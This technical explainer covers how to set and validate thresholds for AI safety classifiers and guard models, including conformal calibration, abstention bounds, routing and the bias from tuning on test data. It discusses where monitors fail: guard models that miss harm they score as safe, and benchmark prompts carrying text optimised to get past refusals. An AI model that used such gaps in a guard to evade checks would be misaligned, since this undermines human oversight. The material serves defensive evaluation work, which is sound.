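Conformal calibration selects one of the operating points that a classifier's scores already allow, so it can't improve the classifier's ranking of cases. Someone who knew the test labels could choose the same point by hand, but conformal calibration lets the operator choose before seeing any labels from deployment.

Whether the stricter point is better depends on the classifier and on how harmful each kind of error is. Suppose the classifier in the running example had the error rates from the email test. With Claude, moving to the conformal threshold would cut false alarms from 3,960 to 792 a day and raise missed prompts from 62 to 125, or about 50 fewer false alarms for each extra miss. With GPT-4o, false alarms would fall from 1,485 to 99 and misses would rise from 113 to 436, or only about four fewer false alarms for each extra miss. An operator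 who considers one miss as bad as ten false alarms would accept the change for Claude but not for GPT-4o. Bista and colleagues also reject GPT-4o with fixed scores at this target.

BERT would produce about 594 false alarms and 5 misses at its conformal threshold, far better than either of the others at any threshold. But it was trained on emails from the same four collections. A simple text classifier could identify which collection an email came from with 97.7% accuracy, so BERT may have learned partly to recognise collections rather than unwanted email.

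The BERT results also show that conformal calibration changes little when the scores are already good. In the earlier simulation, where 2% of emails were unwanted, calibration reduced false alarms from 83 to 58 per 10,000 emails and raised precision from 71% to 78%. But the raw threshold had already met the 1% target, so these gains came from the calibrated threshold happening to be stricter.

### Smaller calibration sets and other sources of email

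The developers drew random subsets of the 2,000 calibration emails to see how many BERT needed. The average false-positive rate was 0.6% at every size, but the standard deviation was 0.6 percentage points with 100 emails, 0.3 with 500 and 0.2 with 1,000. Recall averaged 98.8% with 100 emails and at least 99.4% with 500 or more. The developers recommend using at least 1,000 legitimate examples.

The reported standard deviation for the full set is zero only because there is one way to draw all 2,000 emails. Under the Beta distribution described earlier, rates from new sets of 2,000 would vary around 1% with a standard deviation of about 0.2 percentage points.

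They also calibrated on legitimate emails from one collection and tested on another, using collections from Enron, the energy company, and SpamAssassin, a spam-filtering project. BERT's false-positive rate on SpamAssassin was 2.1% when calibrated on Enron, twice the target, and 1.1% when calibrated on SpamAssassin. The test included only 801 SpamAssassin emails, so the difference is about 17 false alarms against 9.

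Coarse scores can magnify or hide the effect of changing the calibration source. GPT-4o's false-positive rate on Enron emails was 0.1% after calibration on Enron and 1.7% after calibration on SpamAssassin. These results are consistent with the threshold moving by a single score. The lower threshold was acceptable on SpamAssassin, where it gave a false-positive rate of 0.8%, but it flagged too many Enron emails. Claude's rates were 0.8% on Enron and 0.6% on SpamAssassin with either calibration source, presumably because its threshold stayed at the same score.

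### Prediction sets for truth probes

Researchers can also apply conformal methods to probes on a model's activations. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, trained probes to classify statements as true, false or neither. They used 16 open models, each with about 3 to 15 billion parameters, and 22,655 statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. The "neither" statements contained invented names, such as those of a city and a country that don't exist, so the models couldn't have learned whether the statements were true.

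The developers used about 55% of the statements for training, 19% for calibration and 25% for testing. They set α at 0.1, and the probe abstains unless its prediction set contains exactly one label.

Conformal calibration guarantees that the prediction set contains the data set's label with a probability of at least 90%, averaged over statements like those used for calibration. Single-label verdicts can be right less often than that. If 40% of statements got several labels, always including the right one, up to one in six of the remaining verdicts could be wrong. The guarantee also applies only to the data set's labels, while the probes are meant to detect what the model itself has learned. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out that a model's knowledge can differ from the labels people assign.

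They also tested probes trained and calibrated only on true and false statements. If these probes had captured truth, the statements with invented names should have fallen outside both groups and received an empty set. But the probes often confidently labelled them true or false. In an example with Llama-3-8B, most of the statements about cities that used invented names fell inside the accepted regions.

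The scoring rule explains this failure. These probes place every statement on a line from false to true, and the further a statement lies towards the "true" end, the better the label "true" fits, without limit. Only statements near the middle can get an empty set, so an unfamiliar statement that lands near either end gets a confident label. A safety probe with two labels could make the same mistake on a type of prompt missing from its calibration data. Adding a "neither" class to the training and calibration data worked much better here, but it requires knowing in advance which kinds of unfamiliar cases to include.

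### A bound on the guard model's own score

*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) uses conformal methods to bound the risk of text generated by a language model. The system checks each claim as the model generates it. If a guard model scores a claim as too risky, the system deletes it and the language model generates a replacement.

The risk of an answer is one minus the guard model's probability that the answer is safe. One procedure certifies a configuration of the system by measuring the average risk on calibration prompts and computing an upper limit that holds with a chosen confidence. It uses the smaller of two limits, one from a refined version of Hoeffding's inequality and one from the binomial distribution. For example, if 500 independent calibration prompts gave an average risk of 5%, the limit at 95% confidence would be about 7.5%. A second procedure certifies several configurations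 at once by dividing the permitted chance of error among them, so an operator can safely choose any that pass.

Kang and colleagues tested the system with two Llama models on two collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and JailbreakBench, with added text optimised to get past the models' refusals. With the risk limit set at 10%, the measured risk stayed below it in every configuration they tested. The system took about 7 seconds per answer, or under 5 with stored intermediate results. Generating ten answers and keeping the one that the guard model rated safest took more than 40 seconds and had a higher average risk.

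The proof bounds the average risk over prompts like the calibration prompts, so an individual answer can exceed the limit. More importantly, the bound applies to the guard model's score, not to actual harm. If the guard model scores a dangerous answer as safe, that answer adds almost nothing to the measured risk. The filter also uses the same guard model to choose which claims to delete, so it lowers the measured risk even where the guard model is wrong. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the certificate depends heavily on the quality of the guard model. To bound actual harm with the same formulas, they would need people to label the answers to the calibration prompts.

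## How is the threshold for abstaining set?

A classifier that can abstain and send cases to a reviewer needs a rule for when to do so. With conformal prediction, the system acts on a case if the prediction set contains exactly one label, and abstains otherwise. With a confidence cut-off, the system acts if the classifier assigns a high enough probability to the most likely label.

With two labels and a single conformal threshold, these rules both answer only when the classifier's confidence passes a cut-off. In the earlier examples, a conformal threshold of 0.35 leaves exactly one label when confidence is at least 0.65, and a threshold of 0.6 does so when confidence is above 0.6. The rules differ in how the operator chooses the cut-off. With conformal calibration, the operator aims for a given coverage, while with selective classification, the operator aims to answer as many cases as possible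 at a given selective risk, which is the error rate among the answered cases.

### From costs to an error target

In 1970, C. K. Chow analysed the trade-off between errors and rejections in pattern recognition. Under Chow's rule, a system abstains when acting has a higher expected loss than abstaining. Suppose the loss is 1 for a false alarm, 10 for a miss and 0.2 for a review. If a prompt has a probability h of being harmful, passing it has an expected loss of 10h, which is less than that of a review when h is below 2%. Flagging it has an expected loss of 1 − h, which is less than that of a review when h is above 80%. The system should therefore pass prompts below 2%, flag those above 80% and send the rest to a reviewer.

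Chow's rule needs known costs and probabilities that match observed frequencies. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) point out in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* that meaningful costs are hard to state in many applications. They instead let the user choose a tolerated selective risk and look for the threshold that meets it with the highest answer rate. Like conformal calibration, this approach uses the score only to rank cases.

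Plotting selective risk against answer rate for every cut-off shows how much each extra abstention improves accuracy. Geifman and El-Yaniv drew such curves for a classifier of ImageNet photographs, using different ways of ranking the images. At an answer rate of 60%, the same classifier had an error rate of 10% when they ranked images by its highest probability, and over 20% when they ranked them by how much its output varied as parts of the network were randomly switched off.

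### Why coverage does not bound selective risk

Suppose conformal sets have 90% coverage, no set is empty, and the system abstains on the 20% of cases that get both labels. A two-label set always contains the true label, so all the errors fall on the 80% of cases that the system answers. Errors make up 10% of all cases, so 10/80, or 12.5%, of the answers are wrong.

With two labels, the general relation is

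selective risk = (1 − coverage − share of empty sets) / answer rate

| Coverage | Two-label sets | Empty sets | Answer rate | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 10% |
| 90% | 20% | 0% | 80% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 60% | 0% | 40% | 25% |
| 90% | 0% | 6% | 94% | 4.3% |

If 90% of cases got both labels, every answer could be wrong and coverage would still be 90%.

Empty sets have the opposite effect, because they count against coverage but produce no answer. Zwart shows that when the two probabilities add up to 1, a given pair of thresholds can produce two-label sets or empty sets, but not both. With a strong classifier and empty sets, the selective risk is lower than α, the tolerated error rate for the sets. Two-label sets appear when the two nonconformity thresholds add up to more than 1, which happens with weaker classifiers. The selective risk is then higher than α,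 so the coverage target is most misleading for the classifiers that most need to abstain.

The operator counts how many cases of each true label fall into each type of prediction set, using the separate audit set that Zwart recommends. These counts give estimates of the answer rate and the selective risk, with error margins. But an audit only measures a rule that is already fixed. To choose a cut-off that meets a target, the operator needs a bound that still holds after the operator has tried several cut-offs.

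### An exact bound at each cut-off

Suppose a classifier re-examines prompts flagged by a first stage that uses less compute, so it sees many harmful and many harmless prompts. The operator wants to be 95% confident that at most 5% of the classifier's automatic verdicts are wrong. The operator chooses five candidate cut-offs before looking at 1,000 labelled calibration prompts.

At any one of these cut-offs, the calibration prompts that the classifier answers are a sample of those it will answer in use. If the prompts are independent, the number of wrong answers k among m answers follows a binomial distribution. The Clopper–Pearson upper limit is the error rate b at which so few errors would be improbable:

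P(Binomial(m, b) ≤ k) = γ

Here γ is the accepted chance that the true error rate exceeds the limit. The invented counts below give these limits for γ = 5% and γ = 1%.

| Confidence cut-off | Answered | Wrong | Observed error | Limit at 95% confidence | Limit at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 400 | 6 | 1.5% | 2.9% | 3.6% |
| 0.97 | 550 | 13 | 2.4% | 3.7% | 4.3% |
| 0.95 | 700 | 24 | 3.4% | 4.8% | 5.4% |
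| 0.90 | 800 | 32 | 4.0% | 5.3% | 5.9% |
| 0.80 | 900 | 43 | 4.8% | 6.1% | 6.7% |

An operator who looked only at the observed error would choose 0.80 and answer 90% of prompts, although the true error rate could easily be above 5%. Using the 95% limits helps, but each of the five limits has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so the chance that at least one is too low could be as high as 25%. The Bonferroni correction divides the accepted 5% chance equally among the five cut-offs, allowing 1% for each, so the operator uses the 99% limits. The operator then chooses 0.97 and answers 55% of prompts.

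*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) describes a less conservative alternative, which tests the cut-offs in a fixed order and stops at the first one that fails. A cut-off passes if the test rejects the hypothesis that its risk is too high. Here the operator would start with the strictest cut-off and use the 95% limits throughout. The cut-offs 0.99, 0.97 and 0.95 pass and 0.90 fails, so the operator would choose 0.95 and answer 70% of prompts.

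The procedure can approve an unsafe cut-off, meaning one whose true error rate is above 5%, only if the first unsafe cut-off in the order passes its test. The chance of that is at most 5%, so no correction for multiple tests is necessary. The operator must choose the order without looking at the calibration data. A good order starts with cut-offs that are likely to be safe, but the first one can't be so strict that it leaves too few answered cases. Even with no errors, a cut-off needs 59 answered cases to pass a 5% limit at 95% confidence.

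Several recent methods apply these bounds to language models that answer questions. *COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues) accepts a threshold only if every stricter one also passes. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) uses the Bonferroni correction over a preset list of thresholds. Its proof covers this procedure, but its printed algorithm tries every calibration score as a threshold without correction, so it could accept a loose threshold that passed by luck after stricter ones had failed.

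Geifman and El-Yaniv reduce the number of tests with a binary search. With 5,000 calibration cases, the search tries only 13 cut-offs, and each gets a thirteenth of the accepted chance of failure. They tested it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories, using a network with an error rate of about 6.5%. For a target error rate of 1% at 99.9% confidence, the network classified 79% of the test images and was wrong on 0.9% of those. The test error also stayed below the bound for the five looser targets.

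### Why conformal risk control needs a loss that moves one way

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend split conformal prediction from coverage to other kinds of error. The operator defines a loss for each case and chooses the least cautious setting at which

(sum of the n calibration losses + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where B is the largest possible loss. The expected loss on a new case is then at most α, on average over calibration sets. The method requires that a more cautious setting never increases the loss on any case.

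A loss of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct answer or an abstention qualifies, because raising the cut-off can only remove wrong answers. With the 1,000 prompts above and an α of 3%, the formula allows at most 29 wrong answers, so the operator can choose a cut-off of 0.95, which gives 24 wrong answers, but not 0.90, which gives 32. This limits wrong answers to 3% of all prompts, or up to 4.3% of the system's answers if it answers 70% of prompts.

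The proof adds the new case to the calibration set, as if its loss were known, and takes the least cautious setting that keeps the average loss over all n + 1 cases at or below α. The formula uses the largest possible loss for the new case, so the setting it selects is at least as cautious. If extra caution never increases a loss, the new case's loss at the formula's setting is no higher than at the proof's setting. Exchangeability guarantees that the new case's expected loss at the proof's setting is at most α, so its expected loss at the formula's setting is also at most α.

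Selective risk doesn't satisfy the condition, because raising the cut-off removes correct answers as well as wrong ones. Suppose a classifier gives 200 answers, with five errors among the 100 most confident and one among the rest. Keeping only the 100 most confident raises the error rate from 3% to 5%. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) gives each case a loss of 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a correct one and α for an abstention. If the average loss is α or less, so is the selective risk. But when a higher cut-off turns an answer into an abstention, the loss falls from 1 to α if the answer was wrong and rises from 0 to α if it was correct.

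Language models can be wrong with full confidence, so even a very strict cut-off may leave many errors. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) measured uncertainty by sampling several answers to each question and checking how much their meanings differed. Qwen3 4B gave consistent answers to many trivia questions it got wrong and many it got right, so no cut-off on this score can separate the two groups. With Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, scores of this kind couldn't bring the error rate below 15% unless the system abstained on nearly everything. Adding a probe trained to predict whether the answer was correct allowed lower error rates. The four models tested had only 3 to 8 billion parameters, so the problem may be larger or smaller in frontier models.

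Without the one-way condition, conformal risk control can fail by an arbitrary amount. If an operator tries many unsafe cut-offs, one may look safe on the calibration data by luck. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) proves that the expected loss can exceed the target α by an amount that grows with √(log m / n), where m is the number of cut-offs and n the number of calibration cases. For 100 cut-offs, the guarantee allows an excess of 5.6 percentage points with 1,000 cases, which is more than a 5% target, and 1.8 points with 10,000.

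The excess can be much smaller when confidence ranks errors well. Angelopoulos tested an ImageNet classifier with 1,000 calibration images and a target of 90% accuracy among its answers. Resampling the calibration data gave an estimated excess of 0.6 percentage points. Conformal risk control without a correction gave accuracy just below 90%, and subtracting the estimated excess from α raised it to just above 90%. Learn then Test was more conservative, partly because it bounds the risk of the chosen cut-off with high probability rather than on average. The resampling estimate has no proven guarantee, so the fixed-order test is a better choice for an operator who needs one for the threshold in use.

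### A separate limit for each verdict

When harm is rare, a single limit on selective risk has the same weakness as a single coverage target. In the running example, the classifier's overall error rate is 1.1%, but 52% of its flags are wrong, compared with 0.1% of its passes. An operator should therefore set separate limits on the share of wrong flags and the share of wrong passes.

The fixed-order test and the Bonferroni correction can both handle pairs of thresholds. *Risk Control for LLM as a Judge with Abstention*, a worked example for the Python library MAPIE, sets a lower and an upper threshold for a model that judges whether answers contain invented information. The targets are at least 80% accuracy for "invented" verdicts, at least 85% for "not invented" verdicts, and at most 20% abstentions. Three pairs of thresholds met all the targets with 90% confidence, and the example uses the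 pair with the fewest abstentions, 0.4 and 0.5.

On test data, the judge abstained on 7.7% of answers, and 88% of its "invented" verdicts were right. Choosing the thresholds by observed performance alone set both at 0.4. With those thresholds, the judge never abstained, and 82% of its "invented" verdicts were right, which also met the target. In this case, the guarantee made the judge abstain on some answers without preventing a failure. The judge's scores are simulated, so the example shows how the procedure works but not how well real judges perform.

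### When to act on a cheaper model

When uncertain cases go to a more expensive or more cautious model instead of a person, the trust threshold determines whether the first model's output is good enough to use. *Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) sets this threshold with conformal risk control. The first model scores every possible answer, and the system keeps those that score within a margin of the best. If only one remains, the system uses it. Otherwise, the second model chooses from the remaining answers. Widening the margin never removes an answer from the list, so the loss from excluding a good answer can only fall or stay the same.

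They tested the method on TruthfulQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, with GPT-4.1 nano as the cheap model and GPT-4.1 as the expensive one. The limit is how many percentage points of accuracy the system may lose relative to GPT-4.1. Each result is an average over 30 random splits into 400 calibration and 284 test questions.

| System | Accuracy | Cost per 1,000 questions | Passed to GPT-4.1 |
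|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano alone | 55.9% | $0.03 | 0% |
| Limit of 25 points | 62.1% | $0.19 | 28% |
| Limit of 10 points | 76.6% | $0.41 | 62% |
| Limit of 5 points | 80.6% | $0.52 | 79% |
| GPT-4.1 alone | 83.3% | $0.62 | 100% |

The average loss of accuracy stayed within every limit, but the improvement over choosing a model at random at the same cost was modest. The method did better than random choice by 3.1 percentage points with the 10-point limit and by 1.6 points with the 5-point limit, but worse by 1.1 points with the 25-point limit.

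The limit applies to the loss across all questions, so the loss can be higher among those that the cheap model answers alone. With the 10-point limit, GPT-4.1 nano answered 38% of questions alone. If the whole permitted loss fell on those, nano could have got about 26% of them wrong where GPT-4.1 would have been right. The limit also does not count errors that GPT-4.1 would have made itself.

*Conformal LLM Routing with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Uddin and Bauer, 2026) bounds the failure rate among queries sent to the cheaper of two models. A failure is a query that the cheap model gets wrong and the expensive one gets right. Before either model runs, a small classifier predicts from the query whether the cheap model is safe to use. Uddin and Bauer chose the threshold with the Clopper–Pearson limit at 90% confidence, and compared it with a threshold tuned to meet the target failure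 rate on separate data without a safety margin. The cheap model was Mixtral-8x7B and the expensive one was a 2023 version of GPT-4, which cost about 25 times as much.

| Questions | Permitted failure rate | Threshold | Sent to cheap model | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 30% | Clopper–Pearson | 37% | 28.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 30% | Tuned | 60% | 31.7% |
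| General knowledge (MMLU) | 20% | Clopper–Pearson | 90% | 19.1% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 20% | Tuned | 93% | 19.6% |

The tuned threshold missed its target on the mathematics questions, but this is weak evidence against it because it comes from one split of the data. Only about 670 test questions went to the cheap model under that threshold, so the standard error of the failure rate is about 1.8 percentage points, larger than the 1.7-point miss. The method's guarantee also has a gap, because the method picks the least strict threshold that passes without correcting for the number it tries. It relies instead on the failure rate falling almost steadily as the threshold rises. Uddin and Bauer checked that this was nearly true in their data, and note that a fixed-order test wouldn't need the assumption.

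They also give a condition for whether any threshold can meet the target. If a share π of queries is safe to send to the cheap model, some threshold must satisfy

(share of safe queries accepted) / (share of unsafe queries accepted) ≥ (1 − π)(1 − α) / (πα)

For the mathematics questions, the ratio had to be at least 1.28, which even a weak classifier could reach. Automatic flagging is much harder when harm is rare. If 1% of prompts are harmful and the operator wants 90% of automatic flags to be right, then by the same formula recall must be at least 891 times the false-positive rate. At 90% recall, the false-positive rate can be at most about 0.1%.

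### How well confidence ranks a moderator's errors

Every cut-off works only if the classifier is less confident when it is wrong. Hu measured this on Safety-Flag for language models used as moderators. Safety-Flag takes about 200 items from each of seven benchmarks, which cover harmful replies, harmless prompts that sound dangerous, immoral actions, jailbreaks, unsafe conversations, toxic dialogue and veiled attacks on social groups. The table compares each model's error rate on all items with its error rate on the half it was most confident about. The last column is calculated from the other two.

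| Model | Error on all items | Error on most confident half | Error on least confident half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 4.4% | 22.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 8.4% | 26.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 25.5% | 12.0% | 39.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 24.7% | 39.7% |

Abstaining on the least confident half helped every model, but OLMo was still wrong on a quarter of the items it kept. Its confidence scores didn't separate right answers from wrong ones well, even though it had nearly the lowest calibration error of the six general-purpose models. Temperature scaling keeps the items in the same order, so it changes none of the figures in the table and can't lower the selective risk at a given answer rate. It is useful for Chow's rule, which assumes the probabilities are accurate.

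The choice of confidence score affects how well errors are ranked. For all six models, the probabilities the model assigned to its verdict ranked errors better than the confidence it stated in words or numbers. Agreement among repeated answers was a weaker signal.

### What abstaining costs

In the running example, abstaining on half of all cases would send 50,000 prompts a day to reviewers. Even an 8% abstention rate, the share that Kramár and colleagues passed to a stronger model, would mean 8,000 reviews a day. At one minute each, they would take 133 hours, or nearly 17 eight-hour shifts. If the classifier abstained on 80 of 1,000 audit prompts, the true abstention rate could be anywhere from 6.4% to 9.9%, or 6,400 to 9,900 reviews a day. If reviewers fall behind and the operator lets the waiting prompts through, those prompts become automatic passes that the bound doesn't cover.

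Reviewers also make mistakes, so the error rate of the whole system is

answer rate × selective risk + (1 − answer rate) × reviewers' error rate on the cases they receive

If Gemma-2-9B passed the half of the items it was least confident about to perfect reviewers, the overall error rate in Hu's data would drop from 17.3% to 4.2%. If the reviewers were wrong on 10% of those items, the overall rate would drop to 9.2%, and if they were wrong on 26%, it would not improve. Hu's results cover only the items that the model keeps, so they don't show which reviewer error rate is realistic.

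Overman and Bayati's safety test assumes perfect review. It uses 3,552 prompts, each with two replies, and the more helpful reply is also the more harmful. GPT-4.1 scores helpfulness, and uncertain cases go to a rule that uses the severity labels to pick the safer reply. Average harm stayed within every limit they set, and the system chose the helpful reply more often than a random mixture of the two would have at the same level of harm. A human reviewer would sometimes disagree with the labels, and the bound does not account for this.

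Reviewers are likely to make more errors on these cases than on ordinary ones, because cases that confuse a classifier are often ambiguous to people too. Hu left some of the most ambiguous material out of Safety-Flag by excluding statements about social groups that people had rated 3 for toxicity on a scale of 1 to 5. A deployed moderator would have to handle such statements and would probably send many of them to review.

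The remaining labels are also open to dispute. Hu had two AI models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, relabel 150 items from six of the benchmarks. The models agreed closely with the benchmark labels, with kappa scores (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.89 and 0.87. If items are split evenly between two classes, those scores still mean that each model disagreed with about 6% of the labels. A selective risk of 1% measured against such labels would mostly show that the classifier had learned the labellers' habits.

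A few wrong labels can also change the cut-off. In the worked calibration, 24 of the 700 answers at the 0.95 cut-off were wrong, and the upper limit was 4.8%. If annotators had mislabelled two of the prompts that the classifier judged correctly, those verdicts would have counted as errors, the limit would have been 5.1%, and the cut-off would have failed. If both prompts had confidence scores between 0.95 and 0.97, the operator would have had to raise the cut-off to 0.97, and the answer rate would have dropped from 70% to 55%.

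## Why does a threshold tuned on the evaluation set overstate performance?

Conformal calibration and the binomial limits both use data to choose a threshold and correct for doing so. In many evaluations, the developer picks the best of many thresholds on a test set and reports its results on the same data without a correction. This is called in-sample threshold selection, and on average it overstates the classifier's performance, even if every label is correct.

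How tuning on the evaluation set overstates performance depends on the developer's aim. Some developers choose the threshold that maximizes a measure such as F1, while others choose the one that gives the highest recall while keeping the false-positive rate under a limit.

### Keeping the highest score

At any threshold, the result on a test set is the classifier's true performance plus an error that depends on which cases happened to be in the set. The error raises the result at some thresholds and lowers it at others. A developer who chooses the threshold with the highest result will tend to choose one where the error raised the result.

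Let Ŝ(t) be the measured performance at threshold t. The highest measured result is always at least as high as the result at any one threshold chosen in advance. Averaging over all the test sets the developer might have drawn gives

E[max Ŝ(t)] ≥ max E[Ŝ(t)]

If each measurement is right on average, the right-hand side is the true performance at the best possible threshold. On new data, the developer's chosen threshold can't beat that and will usually fall a little short, which widens the gap between reported and true performance. *Ensemble Bootstrapping for Q-Learning* (2021) proves the inequality for agents that learn by trial and error, which overrate their best action when they estimate its value this way.

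The Youden index is recall minus the false-positive rate, so it is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for a useless one. Suppose a classifier returns random scores, and a developer tests it on two harmful and two harmless prompts. Ranking the prompts by score gives six possible orders of harmful and harmless, all equally likely.

| Order, highest score first | Best Youden index | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
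| Harmful, harmful, harmless, harmless | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful, harmless, harmful, harmless | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Harmful, harmless, harmless, harmful | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Harmless, harmful, harmful, harmless | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Harmless, harmful, harmless, harmful | 0 | 0.25 |
| Harmless, harmless, harmful, harmful | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.42 | 0.5 |

The true Youden index is 0 at every threshold, but the best measured one averages 0.42. With n prompts of each kind, the average is

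(4ⁿ / C(2n, n) − 1) / 2n

where C(2n, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from 2n. This is a little under 0.89/√n. It comes to 0.084 with 100 prompts of each kind and 0.028 with 1,000.

The overstatement is smaller for a useful classifier, because only thresholds near the true optimum are likely to be chosen. Suppose harmless and harmful scores follow normal distributions with means of 0 and 2 and a standard deviation of 1. The best possible Youden index is then 0.68. With 100 prompts of each kind, the reported index averages about 0.71 and the true index at the chosen threshold averages about 0.67, according to a large-sample approximation. With 1,000 of each, the averages are about 0.69 and 0.68.

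A developer can estimate the overstatement by resampling. The software described in *cutpointr* (2020) draws cases from the data set with replacement, chooses a threshold on the cases drawn and measures its performance on the cases left out. In the worked example, the median sum of sensitivity and specificity was 1.76 on the cases drawn and 1.72 on those left out. The medians differed even though 777 of the 1,000 resamples led to the same threshold.

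The chosen threshold is often unstable. *Beyond Modified Transudates*, a study of a test for a viral cat disease, chose the best threshold again on each of 3,000 resamples of its data. The middle 95% of these thresholds ranged from 3.62 to 17.42, while the AUROC stayed between 0.924 and 0.990.

A tuned threshold can vary widely with the tuning data without greatly overstating performance. In *Gate AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) evaluated a commercial detector of jailbreaks and malicious instructions by dividing their data into five parts and testing on each in turn. The thresholds with the highest F1 on the tuning data ranged from 0.20 to 0.65, but F1 at these thresholds on the held-out parts stayed between 98.5% and 98.7%. Thresholds across a wide range performed almost equally well on this measure, so choosing the best gained little.

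The simplest remedy is to choose the threshold on other data. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) presents a guard model that decides whether an AI agent should carry out an action, ask the user first or refuse. Its developers first tried a full range of thresholds on the test set and labelled the results as a post-hoc analysis. They then repeated the work, using held-back training data to choose the threshold that minimised the sum of two error rates, one for asking needlessly and one for acting without asking, which is equivalent to maximising a Youden index. They fixed the threshold at 0.65 before evaluating it once on each of two test sets, and their main conclusions held.

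### The winner's curse for F1

The threshold that scores best on the evaluation set is often one whose performance that set overestimates, just as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's worth. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) applies this idea, called the winner's curse, to thresholds and shows that F1 is especially vulnerable when the class of interest is rare.

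Their example is a classifier whose scores carry no information, so the best strategy for F1 is to flag everything. With 1,000 prompts, 10 of them harmful, this gives an F1 of about 0.02. But if the prompt with the highest score happens to be harmful, a threshold that flags only that prompt has perfect precision and 10% recall, for an F1 of 0.18. On new data, the same threshold would have an F1 of about 0.002.

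A less extreme accident is enough to mislead the developer. Any threshold that flags 90 prompts or fewer beats flagging everything if at least one of the flagged prompts is harmful. There is a 61% chance that at least one of the 10 harmful prompts is among the 90 highest-scoring prompts. So in most test sets of this size, a strict threshold looks better than the one that is really best.

A larger test set helps only once it is large enough. If a share b of the cases is harmful, Lipton and colleagues show that flagging only the top case can beat flagging everything as long as the number of cases is below about

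(1 − b) / b²

Up to that size, the probability of this doesn't shrink as the test set grows. The limit is 9,900 cases when 1% are harmful and about a million when 0.1% are. For each of several base rates, Lipton and colleagues also ran 10,000 simulations of a million cases each. At the lowest base rates, the chosen threshold typically flagged only a small fraction of the cases.

Tuning the threshold on the evaluation set tends to inflate accuracy less than F1, because accuracy averages over all cases at every threshold, while F1 at a strict threshold depends heavily on the few cases that the classifier flags. A good safety classifier makes many correct flags at its best threshold, so its F1 is much less prone to inflation than that of a classifier with random scores. The risk is greatest when the classifier is weak, the type of harm is rare or the test set is small.

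Tuning a threshold on the evaluation set can also overstate precision. *Predictive Value Generalization Bounds* (Vemuri and Srebro, 2020) derives limits on the error in measured precision that hold at all thresholds simultaneously. With 10,000 cases and 95% confidence, the limit is about 6 percentage points if the classifier flags 5,000 cases and 32 points if it flags 1,000. In one simulation with 10,000 cases, the threshold with the highest accuracy flagged only one case, too few to give useful information about precision. The paper suggests computing lower confidence limits for the accuracy of positive verdicts and of negative verdicts, then choosing the threshold that maximizes the smaller limit.

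### Landing on the edge of a limit

A developer who must keep the false-positive rate at or below 1% can gain recall by lowering the threshold until one more false alarm would break the limit. If the classifier then flags k of the n harmless test prompts, the threshold equals the (k + 1)-th highest score among all n.

A new harmless prompt causes a false alarm if it scores above that one. In other words, it must rank among the top k + 1 of all n + 1 harmless prompts. If no scores tie and the new prompt is exchangeable with the test prompts, all ranks are equally likely, so

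expected true FPR = (k + 1) / (n + 1)

The developer reports k/n, which is lower than the expected true rate of (k+1)/(n+1). If the classifier flags 2 of 200 harmless prompts, the reported rate is 1.0% and the expected true rate is 3/201, or 1.49%. If it flags none of 100, the reported rate is 0% and the expected true rate is 1/101, or 0.99%.

If the prompts are independent, the true rate follows the Beta distribution described earlier, with parameters k + 1 and n − k. Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws*, use this distribution to calculate how often a calibration set turns out badly. The last column below uses it to give the probability that the true rate is above 1%.

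| Harmless test prompts | Flagged | Reported FPR | Expected true FPR | Chance that the true FPR exceeds 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0% | 0.99% | 37% |
| 100 | 1 | 1.0% | 1.98% | 74% |
| 200 | 2 | 1.0% | 1.49% | 68% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.0% | 1.10% | 58% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1.0% | 1.01% | 53% |

The formula assumes that the threshold is as low as the limit allows. If the threshold were instead the score of the lowest-scoring flagged harmless prompt, and the classifier flagged only scores above it, the expected rate would be k/(n + 1), slightly below the reported rate. Searching for the highest recall pushes the threshold down towards the next harmless score below that one. If the search tries only scores that occur in the test set, it stops at the lowest harmful score between the two.

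The reported recall is then too high for a 1% false-positive rate, because the threshold produces more false alarms than that. With the two bell curves described earlier, recall is 37% when the actual false-positive rate is 1%. Developers who set the threshold this way on 200 harmless prompts would report an average recall of about 41%.

Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, tested the method on the same two bell curves. They generated 1,000 data sets of 1,000 cases each, about half from each curve, and for each set chose the lowest threshold with a measured false-positive rate of 5% or less. About half of these thresholds had an actual false-positive rate of 5% or less.

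Five-fold cross-validation did no better. Tong and colleagues divided the harmless cases into five groups, measured the false-positive rate in each and chose the lowest threshold at which the average was within 5%. Again, only about half of the thresholds kept the true false-positive rate within that limit. Because there was no model to train, averaging over the five groups gave practically the same rate as measuring all the cases together, so the measured rate at the chosen threshold was still right at the limit.

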